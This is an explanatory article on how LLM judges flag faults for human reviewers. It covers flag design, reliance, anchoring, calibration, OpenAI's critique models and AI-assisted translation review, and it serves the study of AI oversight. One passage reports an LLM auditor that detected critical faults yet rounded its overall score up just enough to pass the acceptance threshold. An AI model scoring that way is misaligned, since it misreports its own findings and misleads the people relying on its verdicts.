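# How LLM judges can explain their flags to human reviewers

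## What a flag can tell a reviewer

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that assesses another model's output against stated criteria. Developers use LLM judges because people cannot read everything a model writes. In *Evalet*, a study of a tool for inspecting judges' verdicts, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) observe that practitioners may have to read hundreds of outputs to find recurring faults, and that this burden leads them to generalize from small samples.

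Many teams have a human reviewer check the judge's flags. A flag signals that an output may have a fault, and the reviewer decides whether it does. Some flags come with only a number, while others name the fault, quote the offending words and give a source to compare them with. Designers of the more detailed flags hope that reviewers will need less time, and that they will believe the judge when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Experiments have only partly supported these hopes.

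### How an LLM judge reaches a verdict

The judge works from a prompt, a written instruction that contains the criteria, the output to assess and the required answer format. The prompt often also includes context, such as the customer's question or a source document. The judge's answer, called its verdict, is a score, a label such as "accurate" or "inaccurate", or a preference between two outputs.

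Published prompts differ in how much they ask the judge to write. The prompt in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tells the judge to consider first whether the output carries out the user's instruction, then its helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness, and to return only an integer from 0 to 9. A prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) presents two answers and asks for a short explanation followed by A, B or, for a tie, C. A flag on a single chatbot answer normally comes from a score or a label, since there is no second answer to compare.

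*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes a judging tool from IBM Research. The tool first prompts the judge to write an open-ended assessment of the output against the criterion. A second prompt condenses that assessment into a short explanation for the user. To choose a verdict, the tool computes how probable the model makes each user-defined label, such as "Yes" or "No", as a continuation of its assessment, and picks the most probable. It also uses these probabilities as a proxy for the judge's confidence that the verdict is correct. Finally, the tool repeats the judgment with the options in a different order and marks in red any verdict that changes.

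A judge's rationale is its written reasons for a verdict. In EvalAssist, the rationale summarizes the first-stage assessment, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that those reasons determined the label. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it states what actually determined the verdict, and they have to test for this separately.

A small change in the criterion can change how much a judge's verdict tells a reviewer. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had LLM judges rate explanations that other models had given for denied requests. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings barely separated explanations with workable advice from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.62. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen explanation with workable advice gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen one without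 it, so 0.5 is guessing. When asked about the outcome of following the advice, one of the judges reached 0.97.

### Two out of five

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot about returning a pair of headphones. The chatbot replies that he can claim a refund within 60 days of delivery, that he should keep the original packaging, and that the money will reach his card in about five working days. The answer is polite and clear, but the shop's policy allows only 30 days. An LLM judge with three criteria (accuracy, completeness and tone) gives the answer 2 out of 5, and the answer goes to a reviewer.

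Each of the three criteria is a quality dimension, and the single score merges them. The reviewer therefore has to repeat the whole assessment by looking up the deadline, the packaging rule and the payment time, considering whether the answer leaves out something important such as return postage, and rereading it for tone. The judge may have spared the reviewer other outputs, but it has saved no work on this one. Kim and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which a model's explanation of T cells for a young child got a middling score for age appropriateness. A user had to reread the text to notice that its simple vocabulary came with war imagery.

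A single score is also unstable, so the refund answer's 2 could be a 3 on the next run. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges scored each response ten times, and at least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most frequent score for that response.

The score also does not reliably follow from the faults the judge detects. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reports on an LLM auditor that checked 23 research packages with deliberately planted faults. For one type of fault, the auditor correctly marked the problem as critical in 22 of the 23 packages but did not lower the score on the affected dimension as far as the rubric required. In 17 of the 23, it rounded its overall mean up just enough to clear the acceptance threshold. The paper suggests having the model produce findings and using a fixed rule to compute the verdict from them.

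A written rationale is less useful to a reviewer when it stays general. One EvalAssist screen shows four summaries of a news article about the auction of a film costume. The judge rejected all four, including one that the user had marked as acceptable. In every explanation, it first calls the summary inadequate and then faults its clarity and coherence. In some, it also names an omission, such as the auction price, but a reviewer who disagrees about coherence still has to find the incoherent sentence.

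### The parts of a flag report

A flag report is everything the reviewer sees along with the flag. For the refund answer, a full one might contain the following.

| Part | In the refund example | What the reviewer can skip or check |
|---|---|---|
| Quality dimension | Accuracy | Can leave completeness and tone aside while deciding on this flag |
| Concern: the specific fault that the judge reports | The refund deadline is wrong | Knows which fact to look up |
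| Marked passage: the exact words tied to the concern | "within 60 days of delivery" | Can go straight to the phrase, and check that the chatbot really wrote it |
| Evidence: material outside the judge's own reasoning | Returns policy: "Customers may claim a refund within 30 days of delivery." | Can compare two numbers without searching the policy |
| Verdict | Inaccurate | Has a definite claim to accept or reject |
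| Confidence | 90% | Can decide how hard to check |

Some judges already return several of these parts. The judge in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) assesses reviews of scientific papers and gives ratings on separate dimensions, written rationales and a confidence level. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test for AI systems that support caregivers, uses a separate judge prompt for each dimension and requires the judge to extract evidence.

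Naming the dimension narrows the search and also helps the reviewer decide how much to trust the flag, since a judge can be good on one dimension and poor on another. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people and an LLM judge assessed 24 explanations of software failures. The judge and the people agreed closely on whether an explanation gave the cause and helped with a fix. They agreed less on whether it was brief enough, and the people also disagreed among themselves about that. A reviewer who knows this can treat a flag about the cause as closer to a finding and a flag about brevity as an opinion.

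Another advantage of the marked passage and the evidence over the rationale is that the reviewer doesn't have to take the judge's word for them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, lists misdescribing responses and inventing flaws among the failures of LLM judges. If the judge had wrongly reported that the chatbot promised 90 days, the reviewer could catch the error by reading the marked passage. Evidence offers weaker protection when the judge selects it. If another clause of the policy gives loyalty members 60 days and this customer is a member, then the judge has quoted the 30-day rule accurately but used it to support a wrong verdict.

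A precise report may make a reviewer more likely to miss errors that the judge did not flag. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person adopts wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the "five working days" in the refund answer is wrong too, and the judge missed it. A reviewer given only the score "2 out of 5" would probably check the number of days, but one who goes straight to the marked passage probably would not.

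### Measuring effort and trust

Review effort is usually measured as time per item, with and without the judge's help, and help does not always reduce it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers labeled quotations from community conversations by theme, and some of the workers saw labels suggested by an LLM. On the main dataset, workers took 54.3 seconds per item without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, depending on the model and the display. Workers who saw suggestions also had to answer a short question about their quality, which may explain the increase, but the researchers found no sign of the saving they had predicted. The suggested labels came with no passage or evidence, so workers who wanted to check one had to read the quotation as closely as before.

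Trust is harder to measure. Many studies ask people how much they trust a system, as Ashktorab and colleagues did with their 15 participants. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concluded that such ratings do not show whether people rely on the AI when they should. Measuring that requires looking at what people do, separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

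An example shows why the separation matters. If a judge raises 100 flags, 80 of them right and 20 wrong, a reviewer who accepts them all makes 80 correct decisions. So does a reviewer who accepts 70 of the right flags and rejects 10 of the wrong ones. The first reviewer is correct on every right flag but on none of the wrong ones, and so adds nothing to the judge's decisions. The second is correct on 87.5% of the right flags and half of the wrong ones, and so catches some of the judge's mistakes.

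The first reviewer shows over-reliance, which means accepting the judge's view when it is wrong. In the shop, such a reviewer would wrongly change the loyalty member's deadline to 30 days because the judge flagged it. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the judge's view when it is right. A reviewer tired of false alarms might dismiss the original refund flag, and an ordinary customer would then send his headphones back on day 45 and get no refund. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is a behavior and should be distinguished from how people feel about a system. Someone can distrust a judge and still accept its flags to get through the queue.

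Even the split figures credit a reviewer with relying on the flag when they would have caught the wrong deadline anyway. To avoid this, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants decide alone first, then see the AI's advice and revise if they wished. Researchers can then measure how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI is right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI is wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) computes two closely related rates for advice from LLMs. However, if reviewers assess the whole answer before seeing a flag, the experiment can't show how much time the flag would have saved, so better decisions and time saved need separate comparisons. Also, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, whose habits may differ from those of professional reviewers.

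### The pull of the first answer

Anchoring occurs when the first answer a person sees pulls their later judgment toward it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes the classic demonstration, in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. The estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. A reviewer who sees "2 out of 5" before reading the refund answer is in a similar position, except that the judge's number, unlike the wheel's, carries some information.

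Order also matters with AI text. In *First Impressions* (2026), people saw an AI summary either before or after a set of user reviews. Their ratings followed the summary more closely when they read it first, while the user reviews had about the same influence in either position.

For numerical judgments, researchers often compute the weight of advice, (F − I) / (A − I), where I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. Someone who starts at 40, sees advice of 60 and ends at 50 has a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues applied a regression version of this measure to 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate shown. The AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. Giving advice this much weight can be reasonable, because averaging with good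 advice improves an estimate, and the experts did perform better overall with the AI. But wrong advice also overturned initially correct estimates, at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Anchoring can also distort measurements of how good a judge is. Schroeder and colleagues found that crowdworkers adopted so many of an LLM's suggestions that the overall distribution of labels changed. When the researchers graded the LLM against those labels, its measured performance rose significantly. A team that grades its judge by how often reviewers uphold its flags would have the same problem.

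### Two uses of confidence

A confidence figure is useful only if it is related to how often the judge is right. Calibration is how closely the two match. If a judge is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 verdicts it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. If only 60 are correct, the judge is overconfident. According to *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), LLMs that state their own confidence are often overconfident.

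The confidence figure can be used to choose which items people see. *JEV-as-a-Judge* describes a system that accepts confident verdicts and passes uncertain ones to a stronger LLM judge. Sending an item to a stronger judge or a person because confidence is below a threshold is called escalation. *InvisibleBench* instead detects uncertainty by scoring some dimensions several times and treating disagreement among the scores as a sign that a person should look. With a threshold of 85%, the shop would act on the 90% refund flag automatically, and no reviewer would open it.

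The other use is to print the confidence figure in the flag report, so that the reviewer knows how much to trust the flag. The figure must be more accurate for this than for routing. Suppose every figure is 20 points too high, so that verdicts at 90% are right only 70% of the time. A team that knows this can still route items well by raising the threshold, because the verdicts are still in the right order from least to most certain. But a reviewer who reads "90%" in the report will think the flag is more reliable than it is.

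It is also less certain that people respond to the figure. Ibrahim and colleagues cite several studies in which indicators of certainty affected over-reliance, but Raees and Papangelis, based on one experiment, list displaying AI uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

The two uses also interact. If the shop sends reviewers only the flags below 70% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated judge will be wrong on more than 30% of the flags they see. A reviewer who has heard that the judge is "90% accurate" will believe far too many of those flags.

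## Written critiques for people who rate model answers: OpenAI's experiments

Chatbot developers pay people to rate their models' answers and use the ratings in training. When raters overlook a fault, training can reward it. OpenAI has therefore tested whether critiques written by a model help raters notice more faults. A critique states one or more concerns, sometimes with marked passages. In most of these experiments, people would have read the answer anyway, so the results show the effect of the explanation, not of choosing which answers to review.

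### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used a task in which a person asks for a summary of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. In one example, the story is about a king called "Minecraft Steve", and the summary gives the setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

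The researchers collected examples from paid labelers and trained a large language model to imitate their work. The same model learned to write summaries, judge whether a summary has a flaw, write critiques, and judge whether a critique is valid and helpful. It answered both judgment tasks with "Yes" or "No". The researchers scored each critique's helpfulness by dividing the model's probability of "Yes" on the last task by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

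In the main experiment, labelers had to write as many critiques of a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by helpfulness score, with the scores shown. These labelers could copy a critique into their own list with one click, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied.

Labelers given written critiques found about 50% more flaws. They criticized 78% of the model-written summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and omissions were the most common type, but labelers also found more major flaws and inaccuracies. They took slightly longer with the critiques because they had more to write, and the task takes ten minutes at most, so there was little time to save.

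A labeler who accepts every suggestion will also report more flaws, whether or not they exist. To check for this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries with a flaw that was hard to detect. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers of these summaries judged about the same share of critiques valid whether labelers had help (71%) or not (73%). These results are better evidence than the raw count, but they come from summaries with a known flaw, so they provide little evidence about how labelers respond to a plausible critique of a good summary.

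### Detecting a flaw and stating it

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether the model could describe the flaws it detected. They had it write two summaries of the same text, then chose between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the summary that the model rated less likely to have a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, people judged which critiques were valid and severe, and the researchers kept the summary that did better in those judgments.

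For summaries, choosing by critique worked less well than choosing by detection, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. If the model could state every flaw it detected, choosing by critique should have worked at least as well, especially since people weeded out the bad critiques. The researchers found a similar gap in a logic puzzle, but critique worked better than detection for addition problems and reading comprehension, so the size and direction of the gap depend on the task.

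An LLM judge's flag can therefore be right even if the concern it states is wrong. Suppose the judge gives the shop's refund answer a 2 and writes that the tone is cold. The reviewer sees that the tone is fine and dismisses the flag, and the customer gets the wrong deadline. Asking the judge to explain itself doesn't prevent this, because a model that has to write a critique will do so even if it has nothing to criticize. The critic of Saunders and colleagues produced critiques even of perfect summaries, and the researchers needed the separate yes-or-no answer to tell when a critique was called for.

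A failed explanation can also be a reason to doubt the flag. Saunders and colleagues suggest that their detector may have recognized the writing style of labelers whose summaries often had faults. In that case the model hasn't located a flaw, so it has none to describe. A reviewer who finds a concern baseless therefore can't tell from the report alone whether the judge detected something it failed to express or guessed well from the style.

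Models sometimes don't mention a flaw simply because the prompt didn't ask them to look for errors, though a judge's prompt normally does. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested 15 LLMs on questions with flawed premises. The models pointed out the flaw far more often when told to check for errors, and with that instruction GPT-4.1 succeeded in 73.2% of cases.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

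Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) examined critiques of computer code. The critic, CriticGPT, is a GPT-4-family model that comments on code written by ChatGPT. One critique can contain several comments, each attached to a quotation from the code.

In a published example, the user wanted a function that opens files only if they are inside the directory "/safedir". GPT-4's solution checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted this check and correctly warned of a security hole, since a directory with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass. It also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the user hadn't asked for anything else.

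The training had four steps.

1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. OpenAI asked them to prefer bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.
2. The same contractors compared four critiques of the altered code: three from LLMs and one made from their own description of the bug. They rated whether each critique included the planted bug, missed other serious problems, or contained nitpicks or invented bugs, and how good it was overall.
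3. The researchers trained a reward model, a second model that predicts the overall rating a contractor would give a critique.
4. They trained the critic by reinforcement learning, which means that it wrote critiques, the reward model scored them, and the training made high-scoring critiques more likely.

The planted bugs give raters something definite to check. Without a planted bug, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests. But people plant different bugs from the ones models make, and CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

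### Missed bugs and invented ones

The more problems a critique lists, the more likely it is to include the real bug, and the more likely it is to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this with a search that runs each time CriticGPT reviews an answer. The search forces the model to begin by quoting a piece of the code and generates four candidate critiques. The reward model picks the best two, and the search extends each with another quotation in four different ways. After three such extensions there are 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidates, and the search returns the one with the highest value of

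r + w × n

where r is the reward model's score, n the number of quoted passages and w a weight that the researchers set.

Suppose one candidate critique has a reward of 1.0 and quotes two passages, while another has a reward of 0.4 and quotes five. With w = 0.1, the first scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. With w = 0.3, the second does, 1.9 to 1.6. A higher weight lets in comments that the reward model scores lower, so the critic misses fewer bugs but reports more that don't exist. The researchers tried four weights, which produced averages of two to five quoted passages per critique, and used the one that averaged four passages as their standard. They did not know which weight would help raters most.

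This trade-off is between recall, the share of real faults that the critic reports, and precision, the share of its reports that are real. The right balance depends on how much work a false report creates for the reviewer. A tool that only marks doubtful words in a translation may reasonably favor recall, because a reviewer can often dismiss a mark quickly. Dismissing an invented bug, however, may require tracing how a whole program works.

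OpenAI's later code reviewer favors precision. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the value of showing a finding as

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

where p is the probability that the finding is correct, S the cost it saves if so, V the cost of checking it and F the damage from a false alarm. Suppose a real bug would cost an hour later on, checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. A finding with a 50% chance of being correct is worth 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes. At 30% it is worth 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, and the tool should keep it to itself. The break-even point is 37.5%. Unlike the weight in CriticGPT's search, which adds the same bonus for every quoted passage, this rule takes the seriousness of the fault into account. It works only if the estimate of p is reasonably accurate.

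### People, critics and both together

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on natural errors, using ChatGPT answers in which an earlier rater had pointed out a clear problem. Contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a human's in 63% of cases. The human critics came from the same pool of contractors, had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per critique. The test leaves out errors that people tend to miss, because a person had already caught each one. On planted bugs, which were harder to find, contractors preferred the model's critiques more than 80% of the time.

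Other contractors wrote their critiques starting from a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They could keep, edit or delete these comments and add their own. In 60% of cases, raters preferred the resulting critiques to those written by unassisted people.

Critiques people wrote with CriticGPT's help were more comprehensive than those they wrote alone, meaning less likely to omit a clear and severe problem. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own critiques, but they contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so their main contribution was to remove false concerns. They usually did not catch bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

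Critiques that get higher ratings don't necessarily lead people to better verdicts. McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques improve verdicts, using difficult problems from programming competitions. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. The critiques did not help significantly. The critic was an early version without the search, and the researchers suspect it had too little computation, because they had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique per solution.

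To study the gap between detecting a flaw and describing it, McAleese and colleagues also trained separate models to predict whether a contractor had tampered with a piece of code. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these detectors was most confidently wrong, critics still described the planted bug about 54% of the time. A system that asks for an explanation only after a low score would miss such bugs.

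### Why 24% and 6% do not compare like with like

CriticGPT also found problems in answers that people had already approved. A version of CriticGPT without the search critiqued a large set of ChatGPT answers, most of them not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. If the critique named a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique's help. In 24% of these cases, the contractor reported that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers that a first rater had called flawless.

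The difference between 6% and 24% doesn't show that critiques make raters four times as likely to notice a fault, because the two figures cover different sets of answers. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic named a problem, while the 6% covers approved answers without that selection. For example, suppose second raters without critiques would mark down 60 of 1,000 approved answers, or 6%. Suppose also that the critic names a problem in 200 of the 1,000, including 40 of those 60. Second raters would then mark down 20% of the selected answers without reading the critiques. Of the 18-point difference, the text of the critiques would account for only four points and the selection for the other 14.

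Some of the 24% may also be mistakes caused by anchoring. A fair test would take only the answers in which the critic named a problem, show the critique to half of the raters, and have someone independently establish which problems were real. Even so, the selection helps decide what people should look at again. The researchers found that prioritizing answers whose critiques had high reward scores increased the chance of catching a problem and reduced the number of invented ones.

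### What later studies found

The 2022 critic predates ChatGPT, and CriticGPT dates from June 2024. Current models are much stronger, so the exact rates of missed and invented faults are out of date, though how people use critiques may change more slowly. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical deployment. Their reviewer, based on OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex models, can search the whole code base and run programs. They report that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms with this access.

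The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), which recorded 29 developers doing 72 code reviews. They reviewed programs with planted faults either without help, with a review by GPT-4, or with a review that named every planted fault and that the researchers presented as automated. The comments appeared beside the code, and developers could keep, change or delete them.

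| | No help | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults found (typical review) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Time (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Developer's confidence in the review, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

With GPT-4's help, developers reported more issues but no more of the planted faults, which were more serious. GPT-4's reviews already named 42% of the planted faults on average, and developers added few. They kept 89% of GPT-4's issues on average and mostly commented where it had commented, while developers without help spread their comments over more of the code. Even the complete review saved no time, since developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time weren't statistically significant, but with only 24 reviews per condition,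 the study could have missed a modest effect.

Other evidence of time saved is weak. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), four of nine developers agreed that an LLM reviewer saved them time, but this is only their impression. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) timed people on an English test. People needed 22.4 minutes to answer the questions themselves and 15.5 minutes to assess a model's critiques. But someone reviewing flags would not have to write the answers anyway, so this difference doesn't show that critiques would save them time.

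A one-sided argument can mislead people when the model is wrong. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers, along with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Everyone could discuss the questions with the model, but half first read its arguments for both answers. Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second experiment, people checked the model's long answers by searching online, some with a research guide written by the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even wrong ones, which can lead to over-reliance. A judge could present both sides by adding to its flag the best case for leaving the output alone.

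Studies of critics in daily use can show what people did with a concern, but not whether it was correct. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment. Trębacz and colleagues report that developers change their code after 52.7% of their reviewer's comments. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 16.6%, since a developer can act on a comment without adopting the code it suggests. It also comes from the company that built the tool, which had tuned it to make fewer and more reliable comments.

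A critic can be useful even when it disagrees with human reviewers. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT raised only 10% of the issues that people had raised about the same code, but about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful. It might therefore supplement a human review, though it would be a poor substitute for one, and someone would still have to filter out the additional issues that weren't meaningful.

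Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code before seeing the automatic review. Reviewers would then search for faults independently, but they wouldn't save time. Developers may not want this order either. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two tools at the Swedish company WirelessCar, one that showed its review at the start and one that answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred the review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

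## Marked error passages in translation review

A judge can also highlight suspected errors in a text instead of writing a critique. This suits translation because a reviewer with the original text can often see what is wrong with a highlighted word. Much of the evidence comes from researchers connected with the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares translation systems every year and has people assess their output.

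### Marking errors, then scoring

*Error Span Annotation* (2024), by Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, describes a review procedure of the same name (ESA). The reviewer sees a document and its translation, split into segments of a sentence or a paragraph. In each segment, the reviewer highlights every faulty passage, which can be as short as one character, and labels it minor or major. Awkward style or wrong grammar is a minor error, while a change of meaning is a major one. If the translation leaves something out, the reviewer highlights a special "[missing]" tag. The reviewer then scores the whole segment from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect meaning and grammar).

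In one example, the English sentence is "I've entered the burrata dimension". The German translation uses *eingegeben*, a verb for entering data rather than a place. This also makes the auxiliary verb wrong, so the reviewer marked two passages for one mistake and gave the sentence a score of 70.

ESA is a compromise between two older procedures. In direct assessment, reviewers only give a score, which is quick but unreliable. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained experts mark each error, state its severity and classify it by type, for example as a mistranslation or a grammatical error. A formula then computes the score:

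score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors)

Under this formula, a segment with two major errors gets −10, and a text twice as long with the same density of errors gets −20, although the quality is the same. Reviewers using ESA don't classify the errors, and they choose the score themselves while looking at the marked errors. In the experiment by Kocmi and colleagues, reviewers typically took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 seconds with MQM.

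### A judge that marks first

Reviewers spend much of their time searching for errors. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan therefore had GPT-4 mark errors before the reviewer saw the translation. They prompted it with the original, the translation and one worked example, and asked it to list the errors with their types and severities.

Reviewers saw only the highlighted passages and their severities, with no written concern, rationale or confidence figure. They could delete marks, change their severity or add new ones, and they chose the final score without a suggestion from the judge.

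The researchers wanted the judge to mark too much rather than too little, because a reviewer can delete a false mark faster than they can search a whole translation for a missed error. Designing CriticGPT involved the same trade-off between missed and invented faults.

The texts came from WMT's 2023 English-to-German campaign and comprised 207 segments of about 18 words each. Each segment had one human translation and 12 machine translations. The researchers hired 21 professional translators, all native German speakers, and compared the assisted reviews with unassisted ESA reviews of the same translations.

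| | Unassisted | With the judge's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked errors per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Planted error marked | 56% | 71% |
| Lower score for the version with the planted error | 86% | 76% |

The two groups of reviewers probably differed in more than whether they had the judge's help. The number of marks, the average score and the planted-error results in the unassisted column are identical to those that Kocmi and colleagues report for eight bilingual reviewers. If these are the same reviews, some of the differences in the table may be due to who the reviewers were.

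### Time per error and time per segment

Zouhar and colleagues emphasize that the judge's marks cut the time per marked error by more than half. However, the time per segment, which determines how long a reviewer needs for a queue of translations, fell by only 10%.

The two results differ because assisted reviews contain over three times as many marks. Assisted reviewers spent 52 seconds and made 1.63 marks per segment, or about 32 seconds per mark, close to the published 31. If they had taken 58 seconds per segment, as unassisted reviewers did, they would still have averaged about 36 seconds per mark. Most of the fall from 71 seconds therefore comes from the larger number of marks. The same division for unassisted reviewers gives 129 seconds per mark instead of the published 71, so the researchers must have averaged that figure differently, and they do not explain how.

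The judge supplied most of the marks, 1.51 per segment, so a reviewer who approved them all without reading would have a very low time per error.

The number of marks also depends on the reviewer. In a second unassisted run by Kocmi and colleagues, ten translators from a different company marked 1.00 errors per segment in the same translations, more than twice as many as the eight bilingual reviewers. The assisted reviewers marked only 63% more errors than these translators.

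The time saved per segment was probably small because reviewers still read the whole text. The correlation between translation length and reviewing time was 0.16 with the judge's marks and 0.19 without them, but it should have fallen much more if reviewers had inspected only the highlights. Reviewers also deleted and redrew some marks to move them a few characters, although the exact position doesn't affect the score. Zouhar and colleagues suggest telling reviewers to leave such marks alone. The study may understate the time saved, because each assisted reviewer handled fewer segments and so had less practice.

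Time per error and time per segment can move in opposite directions. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested clearer instructions, a more detailed tutorial and a scale with described levels, without a judge. Reviewers' time per error fell from 53.9 to 48.0 seconds, but their time per segment rose from 151 to 167 seconds because they marked 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8. Someone who looked only at time per error would wrongly conclude that the changes had made reviews faster.

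### Did reviewers accept the marks blindly?

To check whether reviewers were still reading, Zouhar and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with nonsense. In their example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" becomes "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". They kept the judge's highlights on the rest of the sentence but left the nonsense unhighlighted. Assisted reviewers marked the nonsense in 71% of cases and unassisted reviewers in 56%, so the highlights did not stop most reviewers from noticing an unhighlighted error.

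Unassisted reviewers did better at scoring, however. Each reviewer also scored the undamaged translation, and the version with nonsense should have received a lower score. It did in 86% of unassisted cases but only 76% of assisted ones. One possible reason is that assisted reviewers had already given the undamaged translations lower scores, averaging 75.8 against 79.5, while both groups gave the damaged versions an average of 52.6. Unassisted reviewers may also have noticed some of the nonsense and lowered the score without marking it, in which case the gap between 56% and 71% exaggerates the difference in attention.

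These checks cover errors of omission but not errors of commission, in which reviewers accept false flags. To measure those, the researchers would have had to highlight correct words and count how often reviewers removed the marks. When the judge marked exactly one error in a segment, reviewers deleted the mark in 28% of cases and changed nothing in 62%. We can't tell whether 28% was too low without knowing which marks were right.

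Reviewers accepted fewer of the judge's marks after it missed obvious nonsense that the researchers had planted in a document. The acceptance rate was 84% in the document just before and 73% in the one just after. Caution is reasonable after a visible mistake, but some of the extra rejections may have been under-reliance, because the planted mistake gave no information about the quality of the judge's next marks. The number of edits did not decline over the session, so there was no sign that reviewers became more complacent with practice.

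Assisted reviewers gave lower scores, averaging 76.7 against 81.8 for unassisted reviewers. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the highlights drew attention to the faults. Professional translators do not seem to be harsher in general, since those in the second unassisted run by Kocmi and colleagues gave an average of 84.5. The lower scores may still be more accurate, because they correlated better than the unassisted scores with separate expert annotations of the same translations.

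Assisted reviewers were also more consistent. The correlation between two reviewers' scores was 0.53 with the judge's marks and 0.38 without. When reviewers repeated their work two months later, their new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.49 with the marks and 0.22 without. Because of this consistency, the researchers estimate that 2,000 assisted reviews would rank translation systems as reliably as 2,500 unassisted ones. But they measured reliability by agreement with the ranking from the full set of assisted reviews, and two reviewers who see the same wrong mark may agree because it influenced them both.

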